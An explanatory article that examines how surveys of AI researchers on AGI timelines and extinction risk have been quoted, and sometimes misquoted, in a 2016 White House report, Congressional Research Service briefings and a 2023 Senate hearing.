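# AI researcher survey statistics in legislative testimony and government reports

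## The surveys and what their figures mean

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask people who publish in the field to forecast when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do, and how likely the result is to be a catastrophe. Academics have run such surveys since at least 2009, and the results have appeared in government reports, legislative hearings and international assessments since 2016. Officials have few other numbers to quote, because nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened. Each figure summarises the widely scattered guesses of several hundred or several thousand specialists, and its size depends on who replied, how the question was worded and which kind of summary the person quoting it picked.

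Most of the figures that officials quote come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other researchers had asked experts similar questions earlier, including Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran their survey in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in 2016.

### Who answered

Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods that her team looks up contact details for every author it can find at a set of leading publication venues, writes to each individually, pays participants about $50 and sends reminders. In 2016 and 2022 the team wrote to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and the number of respondents nearly quadrupled.

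Two surveys by other teams also matter for policy documents. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted researchers from NeurIPS and ICML, including some who had answered in 2016, and reported the researchers' forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in 2022 among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

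AI Impacts asks about the arrival of very capable AI in two ways. One question concerns human-level machine intelligence (HLMI; the questionnaire has "high-level"), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerns full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. The table's participation figures for 2019, 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Those for 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article in the Hungarian business press.

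| Survey | People invited | Respondents | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, of full automation by 2136 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524, with forecasts from 296 | 20% | No significant difference from 2016, recontacted respondents aside |
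| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, of full automation by 2164 |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | Target population of 6,323 authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 | 5% | 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, of full automation by 2116 |
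| AI Impacts, 2024 | 19,874 addresses of authors at six venues | 2,052 replies, 1,580 after screening | 10% | 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, of full automation by 2098 |

AI Impacts calculates its dates from an average of researchers' forecasts. In 2023 each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Half were given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years, while the other half were given time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and filled in the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%. For HLMI, the averaged curve from 1,714 respondents reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 date is the midpoint of that curve, not the median of the individual answers, although some publications, including *Artificial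 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), call it a "median estimate", as Grace and colleagues do in places.

The format of the question affected the answers considerably. Respondents asked for years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The choice between tasks and occupations mattered even more. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that outdo people at every task ought to be able to take over every job at about the same time, yet the 2023 survey gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why, but they mention two differences in the set-up. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the question on full automation came after a series of questions about particular jobs, from truck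 driver to surgeon. A minister could accurately quote either date from the same survey.

Other discrepancies are harmless. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022), the first report of that year's results, gave 2059 as the date for HLMI. The later journal article gives 2060, so a citation with either year is faithful to its source.

Hardly any official document can have used the 2024 round, because AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team screened out people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts also warns that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to invite. Its notice of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes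 the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time. That cannot be right, because AI Impacts had heard from 2,778 people a year earlier.

These delays limit which results a government document could cite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* first reported the 2023 results in a January 2024 preprint, and the journal version followed in October 2025. A government paper from the autumn of 2023 could therefore draw on the 2016 and 2022 rounds and on surveys by other teams, but not on the 2023 round, the largest AI Impacts survey, which was still under way.

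### The questions on extinction

One question on outcomes goes to every respondent. Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, respondents divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median (middle) answer for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

The median probabilities for the five outcomes need not add up to 100%, even though each respondent's probabilities do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% from the 2016 survey, which total 80%. For the same reason, the 10% for "on balance bad" and the 5% for "extremely bad" cannot be added to give a 15% chance of a bad outcome.

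Grace came to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so she added two questions that mention extinction directly in 2022 and a third in 2023. Each respondent gets one of the three at random. All three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a phrase that covers futures in which people survive but have no control over what happens. The questions differ in the cause and time limit.

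| Outcome in the question | Number of answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI | 559 in 2022; 2,704 in 2023 | 5% in both years | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | 149 in 2022; 1,321 in 2023 | 5% in both years | 47% |
| Extinction or similar from human inability to control AI | 162 in 2022; 661 in 2023 | 10% in both years | 51% |
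| Extinction or similar from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 in 2023 | 5% | 41% |

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI comes from a 2022 survey question about loss of control. The claim has a real basis, because a median of 10% means that at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more. But the question was answered by 162 people, a random subset of the 738 who took part in the survey, and those 738 were 17% of the people AI Impacts had contacted. "Half of AI researchers" was therefore roughly 80 people. A similar number of respondents answered a version of the question that did not mention loss of control, and their median was 5%.

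The two medians are inconsistent. Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Grace noticed this at once, called it weird, and suggested that different people answered the two questions and that the middle of the distribution lies close to the border between 5% and 10%. This explanation is probably right. If so, a few respondents determined which figure became the median, and whoever quoted the 10% chose the higher of two results that may differ only by chance.

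Another result from 2022 gave the sentence some support. On the question that went to everyone, 48% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. But that question does not mention loss of control, and a quarter of respondents answered 0%. The share at 10% or more fell to 38% in 2023. AI Impacts summarized the 2023 answers more carefully, saying that "a third to a half" of participants gave 10% or more across the four questions. The figures rose in the 2024 round. Portfolio reports a median of 10% on the wording without loss of control, and 51% of respondents at 10% or more across the three extinction questions combined, from 1,489 answers. The sentence is therefore better supported now than when it was based on answers from 162 people, provided that the speaker adds disempowerment to extinction.

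Even the choice between "at least" and "more than" matters. Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, but in the body of the article they report that 41% to 51% gave a chance "greater than 10%" on the extinction questions. Only "at least" can be correct for the loss-of-control wording, because the median answer was exactly 10%. If 51% had answered above 10%, the median would have been higher. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, a writer who copies the wrong phrase may greatly overstate the share.

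Surveys by other teams have mostly produced lower figures. Respondents to a survey by Zhang and colleagues gave the "extremely bad" outcome a median probability of 2%, on a question similar but not identical to the one AI Impacts used. In a 2022 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events.

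### The criticism and the reply

After the 2023 results made headlines, several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that in some, respondents must assume that HLMI will exist, so almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions include no mechanism by which AI would wipe anyone out. Another complaint was that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI as an existential threat. Margaret Mitchell of the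 AI company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, whose own critique a UK government paper cites) suspected that busy senior people ignore emailed survey invitations and that junior people answer them. She also pointed out that AI Impacts does not invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences.

AI Impacts has answered most of these criticisms in detail. The 2023 invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and among those who had thought little or very little about the matter, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was still 5%. On the response rate, Grace cites an analysis of 199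 surveys that found a median of 26% but suggested a rate of around 10% for very long mailing lists. On the funding, she replies that much of the money goes to respondents, to attract people who would otherwise not bother to take part.

The reply refutes the idea that committed campaigners produced the 5% median. It is less effective in defending the 10% figure, because a small change in who answers can shift a median so close to the border. No one can work out what the 85% who never started the survey would have said, and Grace concedes that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate. The two sides are closer on Dietterich's main point, the wording, than the tone of the dispute suggests. Grace agrees that answers change with the framing, and that it remains unclear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction. She defends the survey mainly as evidence against the belief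 that nobody in the field is worried, and she recommends analyzing the issue further rather than acting on the exact numbers.

### Ten answers and four true sentences

An invented example shows how much the choice of statistic can do. Suppose that ten researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that their answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. All of the following sentences are true:

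- The median researcher puts the chance at 5%.
- Researchers put the chance at 10.3% on average.
- Of the researchers, 40% put the chance at 10% or more.
- Of the researchers, 60% put the chance at 5% or more.

A listener who hears only the second sentence will probably imagine a group twice as worried as the group imagined by someone who hears only the first. The mean is so high because one person answered 50%, which contributes 5 of the 10.3 points. If that person had said 90%, the mean would rise to 14.3% and the other three figures would stay the same. If instead the two people at 5% had said 10%, the mean would rise only to 11.3%, but the median would double to 10% and the share at 10% or more would rise from 40% to 60%. A similar shift may well have happened between the two extinction questions of 2022.

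The real answers are skewed in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares the survey with its own audience poll, gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 question about extinction or a similar outcome from future AI advances. Journalists have confused the two. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, reported the 5% as the mean prediction, which is less than a third of the actual mean. Presenting the 16.2% as the typical researcher's view would be just as misleading and would alarm readers more.

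### How to check a citation

Seven checks are enough to compare what an official document or a witness says with the survey behind it.

1. Population: whom did the survey team invite? Authors at machine-learning conferences are not the whole AI industry, and few of them are trained forecasters. An estimate from one named person, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, is not a survey result at all.
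2. Sample size and response rate: how many people answered the particular question, and what share of those invited took part? The total for the whole survey can be several times larger than the number behind the quoted figure.
3. Question wording: did respondents consider every task or every occupation, extinction alone or disempowerment as well, any cause or only loss of control, and was there a time limit?
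4. Statistic: is the figure a median, a mean, a share at or above a threshold, or a year from an averaged curve?
5. Date: when did the researchers answer, and had a newer round come out by the time of the citation?
6. Caveats: does the document pass on the warnings of the survey's authors, above all that answers change with the framing and that AI researchers may be poor forecasters?
7. Weight in the argument: if one deletes the figure, does the document's conclusion fall, weaken or stand unchanged?

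## The 2016 White House report and other early citations

In October 2016, near the end of the Obama administration, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a broad review of AI policy by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The review followed five public workshops and 161 written comments, and it deals mostly with near-term issues such as self-driving cars, drones, jobs and research funding. It mentions a survey of AI researchers on page 23, in a discussion of how the government might track progress in the field.

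The council writes there that "80 percent of respondents believed that human-level General AI will eventually be achieved". It adds that half of the respondents thought this at least 50% likely by 2040, and that most expected general AI to overtake human intelligence eventually. The council uses "general AI" to mean a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The survey named in the footnote is the one Müller and Bostrom reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

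### Who the "AI researchers" were

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of people when there would be a "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. AI Impacts uses the same term for a much higher standard, so dates from the two surveys are not directly comparable. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly outperform every human in most professions, would follow within 30 years, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity.

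| Group | Answers | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
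| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

Two thirds of the answers, 115 of 170, came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophy group as theory-minded, mostly without technical work of their own, and often critical of claims that AI will progress easily. The participants in the general AI conferences mostly do technical work, but they are committed to the minority view that the field should aim directly at general intelligence, so they are unlikely to think the goal is centuries away.

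The council's label is still partly accurate. Of the respondents, 107 came from computer science, 20 from philosophy and 14 from psychology or cognitive science, and Müller and Bostrom addressed the questionnaire to researchers in AI "or the theory of artificial intelligence". But the label covers groups that gave different estimates, and this mix affected the date. The overall median of 2040 matches the median of the largest group, from the general AI conferences, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Readers of a White House report probably take "AI researchers" to mean people like the 100 most cited authors, whose median was 2050, though only 29 of them answered. Müller and Bostrom gave a range of 2040 to 2050 in their abstract, and the council quoted the earlier date.

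People who thought the question foolish may also have declined to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he would not think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. They found no sign that the majority who did not respond expected later dates, but they concede that three answers are too few to be conclusive.

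### The figures against the paper

The sentence about 2040 is a fair reading of a median. Müller and Bostrom excluded the seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% mark, but so few people make little difference. The council omitted the condition that science continues without major disruption, and it changed what respondents were forecasting. Müller and Bostrom had deliberately avoided the terms "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence", because the first provokes resistance and the second belongs to a particular camp. The council used both ideas in its phrase "human-level General AI". Its definition of general AI is also more demanding than the questionnaire's, since a machine could meet the questionnaire's standard by doing most professions as well as a typical worker and still fall short of people at many cognitive tasks. Müller and Bostrom are partly to blame for the confusion,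 because they also write in their conclusion that AI will probably "reach overall human ability" by 2040 to 2050.

The 80% is harder to trace because it does not appear in Müller and Bostrom's paper. When asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never". When given a list of research approaches, 17.8% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Subtracting these figures from 100% leaves 83.5% and 82.2%, and somebody may have rounded one of them down to 80%.

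If the 80% figure did come from the "never" box at the 90% mark, it understates how many respondents expected success. A respondent who thought the probability would level off at 80% expected the machine to be built, but had to tick "never" for 90%. At the 50% mark, only 4.1% of respondents ticked "never".

The council's sentence about surpassing humans matches the survey even less closely. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, then asked how likely superintelligence was within two years and within 30 years. The medians were 10% and 75%. They did not ask whether machines would "eventually" surpass people, with no time limit and no assumption. The council's "most respondents" is probably still true, because a longer period can only raise the probability, but it omits a wide difference between respondents from the general AI conferences,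 at 90% within 30 years, and the most cited authors, at 50%.

### Decades away, and little effect on policy

The council gives its main judgment on general AI on pages 7 and 8, well before the survey appears. It reports a "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI will not arrive "for at least decades", and it agrees. The footnote to that sentence cites no survey. It gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries ahead, which is hardly a consensus on "at least decades", since 2030 is only 14 years after the report. The footnote also mentions that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40.

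Müller and Bostrom's results only weakly support that judgment. Their median of 2040 was 24 years away in 2016, which barely qualifies as decades. The answers were also far too scattered to amount to a consensus. The mean year for the 50% mark was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years, because some respondents gave extremely late dates.

The survey conflicts more clearly with the covering letter. In it, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, write that machines are "very unlikely" to match human intelligence broadly in the next 20 years, or by 2036. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave medians of 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. A straight line between those points gives about 40% by 2036, and the same rough calculation for the most cited authors gives a little under 30%. The questionnaire's lower standard explains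 some of the gap, but a 30% chance is not "very unlikely" on any usual reading. Holdren and Smith may have had good reasons to disagree with the survey, but they do not give any.

The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears are justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This argument does not rely on the survey, so the conclusion would be the same without the passage on page 23, or if the date were 2060 instead of 2040.

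The council's reasoning would not apply if general AI were to arrive within a few years, because it assumes there will be time for work on today's problems to build the capacity to handle later ones. It therefore depends partly on the claim that general AI is decades away, but not on the survey. The council's policy was also more cautious than its summary suggests, because it recommended long-term research. Müller and Bostrom wanted such research too, but based their case on the survey, arguing that superintelligence within a few decades and a serious chance of a bad result were "reason enough" to study the impact before it was too late.

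Critics noticed early the tension between the report's policy conclusion and its survey passage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the long-term risks of AI, quoted the conclusion and then the survey passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), eight days after the White House published its report. Together, the passages say that half of the experts surveyed see at least even odds of human-level AI within 24 years, and that this prospect should have little effect on what officials do now.

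### The case for repeating such surveys

The council cites the survey mainly as an example of a method. It calls the predictions "highly uncertain" but considers surveys of expert judgment useful, especially when researchers repeat them often enough to measure changes in opinion. It also suggests analyzing trends in publications and patents, and using forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, which give people a financial reason to be accurate.

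Few later documents include such a strong warning about their figures. In a footnote on the same page, the National Science and Technology Council cites a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also cites a review of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which placed general AI within the next 20 years. Müller and Bostrom knew of the problem and wrote that such predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when one asks. The median in their own survey was about 27 years ahead. They said they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions. The council's warnings cover the unreliability of such forecasts well but do not describe who answered the survey.

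That matters for the council's proposal, because a repeated survey measures a change of opinion only if it puts the same question to the same sort of people. Müller and Bostrom list several earlier polls. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never". A 2011 poll of 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence gave a median of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's own survey. Both the questions and the audiences changed between these polls, so the results can't establish a rapid rise in optimism. AI Impacts later came closer to what the council proposed by asking machine-learning authors the same questions in several rounds, and the estimated date for HLMI hardly moved until 2023.

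The council's three recommendations on monitoring rely on milestones, achievements that would suggest general AI was getting closer, such as a robot that can do the full range of household cleaning as well as a person. A federal subcommittee was to report on these milestones to senior officials and revise the list as expert consensus changed. Repeated surveys would have been one way to measure that consensus, but the council did not ask any agency to run or fund them in these recommendations.

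### From "at least decades" to "many decades"

In April 2018, the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress, repeated the White House's judgment on timing in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. The report quotes no survey of AI researchers on when general AI will arrive. It states that experts "generally agree that it will be many decades" before the field reaches general AI, and its footnote cites pages 7 to 9 of the White House report, not page 23.

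The claim became stronger as it was repeated. "At least decades" became "many decades", and private-sector experts became experts in general. The repeated version also omitted the range the White House had given in a footnote, which ran from 2030 (12 years away by 2018) to centuries.

The Congressional Research Service revised much of the surrounding text in January 2019 but kept the sentence and added no survey to support it. In the November 2020 edition of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, the footnote still reads "Ibid., pp. 7-9", but the note before it now cites a 2020 guide to AI technology by Greg Allen of the Defense Department, so the reference leads to the wrong document. Someone apparently inserted a new footnote above the old "Ibid." without updating it, which left the claim about expert agreement without a usable source.

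The briefing used the sentence only to set general AI aside so that members could concentrate on narrow AI, the systems built for particular tasks that the armed forces were already buying. The analysis of procurement, autonomous weapons and competition with China would be the same without that sentence.

A better source existed by then. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which AI Impacts and its academic partners had published in May 2017, reported that researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. That estimate fits "many decades" much better than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but citing it would have required the Congressional Research Service to explain that the researchers also saw an even chance of an earlier date.

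### Dates without the dangers

Officials in these years looked to experts for a sense of timing. The White House passage contains no probability of a bad outcome, although Müller and Bostrom asked about outcomes in the same short questionnaire and reported the result in their abstract. On average, respondents gave a 31% probability to a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity, including 18% for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

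The omission affects how the National Science and Technology Council presents the fear of superintelligence. The council describes a future in which people lose control of their destiny or die out, and links it to science fiction and to recent statements by influential industry leaders. It attributes to "many researchers" the more hopeful view that intelligent systems will serve as assistants and teammates. The survey supports that hope, since respondents gave a 52% probability to good or extremely good outcomes. But they also took the danger seriously, which readers could not have learned from the council's report.

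Quoting the 18% would also have created problems. It is a mean, not a median, and it varied greatly by group: 24% among participants in the general AI conferences, 8% among the most cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. The survey's results page on the PT-AI website instead gives 19%, in a list of five outcomes that totals 110%, so those figures cannot be simple averages of answers that each had to total 100%.

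In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%. This figure appeared in the same 2017 paper as the 45-year forecast, eleven months before the Congressional Research Service first told members of Congress that general AI was many decades away.

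## Hearings and expert statements in the US Senate

At a hearing on AI regulation on 25 July 2023, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law heard that general AI might be only a few years away. Five years earlier, the Congressional Research Service had told members of Congress that it was many decades away. The witnesses at the hearing were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.

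Nobody quoted a survey of AI researchers aloud at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing recorded in *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The record contains several percentages, but they concern Google's stake in Anthropic (at least 10%), Microsoft's stake in OpenAI (close to 49%) and the share of Anthropic's contract workers who are in the United States and Canada (more than 75%). Bengio and Russell cited no survey in their written testimony either, although the 2022 AI Impacts results were already public. The senators still heard a lot about what experts think, through the witnesses' own estimates, quotations of famous colleagues and an open statement about extinction.

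### The dates the senators heard

Most of this evidence concerned timing. Some of it is in two documents that the witnesses submitted in advance. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) gives his own views and those of his fellow prizewinners, while *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) mostly quotes other people. The last row of the table gives the survey result that was available at the time.

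| Source of the estimate | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, in writing, for himself, Hinton and LeCun | AI at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades |
| Bengio, aloud | Human-level intelligence | "A few years or decades" |
| Hinton, according to Russell | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 5 to 20 years |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quoted by Russell | Something like AGI | Would not be surprised to see it approached within a decade |
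| Amodei, aloud | AI that can supply the missing steps for a biological attack | 2 to 3 years |
| Amodei, aloud | Truly autonomous AI | More than 2 to 3 years, but perhaps not much more |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% chance by 2060 |

The witnesses' dates are much earlier than the survey's. Hinton's range ends in 2043, 17 years before the date by which the surveyed researchers saw an even chance. The difference in definitions explains some of this, because a machine could beat people at most cognitive tasks and still be unable to do every job, especially physical ones. The witnesses also gave ranges without probabilities. Bengio called his a "plausible timeframe", which could mean he was 50% or 90% confident that the event would fall inside it.

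The senators were not necessarily misled, because the witnesses were right that opinion was shifting towards earlier dates. A senator who relied on the published 2022 survey would have missed this shift. Researchers had answered that survey before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Bengio told the subcommittee that systems like ChatGPT were the reason he and others had changed their minds. He had previously expected human-level AI in a few decades to a century. The next AI Impacts survey, which was not yet available, moved the 50% date from 2060 to 2047. But even 2047 was later than the whole of Hinton's range, so the subcommittee heard mainly from researchers at the early end of the field's forecasts.

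The 2023 survey would also have given Bengio a number for the possibility that worried him most, human-level AI within about five years. He was worried because regulators and scientists would need longer than that to prepare. On the survey's averaged curve, the chance of human-level machine intelligence reaches 10% in 2027, four years after the hearing. His phrase "possibly within the next few years" is a reasonable description of a 10% chance. His statement that there was a "significant probability" of superhuman AI within a few years is harder to reconcile with the survey, unless one counts 10% as significant, as many people would when the possible harm is catastrophic.

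Russell made the broadest claim about what researchers believed. He wrote that "every single AI researcher I have spoken to in the last year" felt that AGI was much closer than previously estimated. This was an informal sample of unknown size, with no fixed question. The researchers he spoke to may not be typical, since he has spent a decade working on how to control powerful AI. The surveys published by then showed no such change. The 2023 round later did, but a shift in the average does not show that every researcher's estimate changed.

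Russell was more cautious than the people he quoted. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce AGI, and he listed three missing pieces: a consistent internal model of the world, a way of building knowledge cumulatively, and the ability to plan and manage activity over long periods. He thought it very difficult to predict when anyone would find them, but argued that this should not reassure anybody. His example was Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

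The story is a warning against relying on expert forecasts at all, including the ones Russell had just quoted. Rutherford was too pessimistic about progress, but Herbert Simon, whose prediction about computer chess appears in the 2016 White House report, was too optimistic. Russell's argument doesn't depend on accurate forecasts. He argues that if nobody knows when AGI will arrive, it is better to prepare too early than too late. Hinton's estimate of 5 to 20 years may make preparation seem more urgent, but the conclusion would be the same without it.

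### How "a couple of decades" became "a couple of years"

In the second round of questions, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, summarised the witnesses' forecasts for superhuman AI by saying "all of you agree we're not decades away", and added that it was perhaps only a couple of years off. None of the three witnesses had said this. Bengio's range extended to a couple of decades, Russell had declined to give a date, and Amodei's two to three years referred to help with biological weapons. Blumenthal had probably merged the biological forecast with the one about superhuman AI. In his opening statement he had already attributed a two-year timeline for biological dangers to "a number of you", though only Amodei gave a similar one at the hearing.

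Bengio corrected Blumenthal a few minutes later, saying that the timeline was very uncertain and could be a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei also distinguished the biological risks from those of truly autonomous models, which he expected somewhat later. Witnesses can correct a senator during the hearing, but survey respondents are usually not there to object when a senator misquotes a median. Even so, someone searching the record for a sentence on timing could easily copy Blumenthal's more quotable version and miss Bengio's correction.

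### "Many more than just the three of you"

Blumenthal described human extinction as a threat "mentioned by many more than just the three of you", by experts with first-hand knowledge of the potential for harm. He did not say how many experts had mentioned it or what share of the field they represented.

Russell's testimony contains the most likely basis for the remark. All three witnesses, along with other leading researchers and heads of AI companies, had signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war.

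Unlike a survey, the statement doesn't show what fraction of the people who read it agreed, because those who disagreed didn't sign. A signature also doesn't imply any particular probability. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign because a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is a very large expected loss, while another who puts it at 10% might refuse because he dislikes the comparison with nuclear war. However, the signatories gave their names and can be asked to defend their views, whereas the public sees responses to the AI Impacts surveys mainly as totals. The statement fully supports Blumenthal's claim that many experts mention extinction, though it would not have supported a claim about most experts, which he did not make.

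The choice of witnesses influenced what the senators heard more than the statement did. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of those who answered the main question on outcomes put the chance of an extremely bad result at 0%. If the subcommittee had drawn three of those respondents at random, the chance that at least one had given that answer would have been 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. All three of the actual witnesses had publicly called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Committees have good reason not to pick witnesses at random, since a hearing on regulation needs people who have thought about regulation, but agreement among three invited experts is weak evidence of agreement in the field.

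The three were not independent of one another either. Both Bengio and Russell relied on Hinton in their written testimony, so a senator who read both might have counted Hinton's opinion twice. Bengio also claimed that LeCun agreed with him on the timing of human-level AI. He did not claim that LeCun agreed on the danger, which does not follow from agreeing on the timing.

### The plane that would not be allowed to take off

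Near the end of his written testimony, Bengio quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper. She writes that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, "it wouldn't be allowed to take off", and that a plane carries 200 people, not eight billion. This is the only argument in his testimony that depends directly on how expert opinion is distributed. The 2022 AI Impacts survey would have supported it, since its respondents were divided in this way.

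The argument is right that a serious dispute among experts about a catastrophe is a reason for caution, even for someone who doesn't know which experts are right, and particularly when the people at risk have no say in the decision. In the passage Bengio quotes, Piper mainly objects that whoever gets there first would make the choice alone.

The comparison is less useful for judging how much weight the experts' opinions deserve. Aircraft engineers have records of millions of flights and know what normally goes wrong, so a worried engineer is probably reporting something he has measured. AI researchers have no such record of superhuman machines. Grounding a plane also just delays its passengers, whereas holding AI back for a long time would delay the help with medicine and climate change that Bengio himself expects from it. These differences don't defeat the case for caution, but they mean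 that disagreement among experts cannot settle how cautious to be.

### What rested on expert opinion

Bengio came closest to offering a statistic about risk. He told Blumenthal that his "calculations" suggested the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not explain the calculation or give the starting probability. A factor of 100 would reduce a 10% risk to 0.1% and a 1% risk to 0.01%, and a legislator might reasonably spend very different sums on those two improvements. No survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts had published asked about such an effect, so the number is one scientist's guess.

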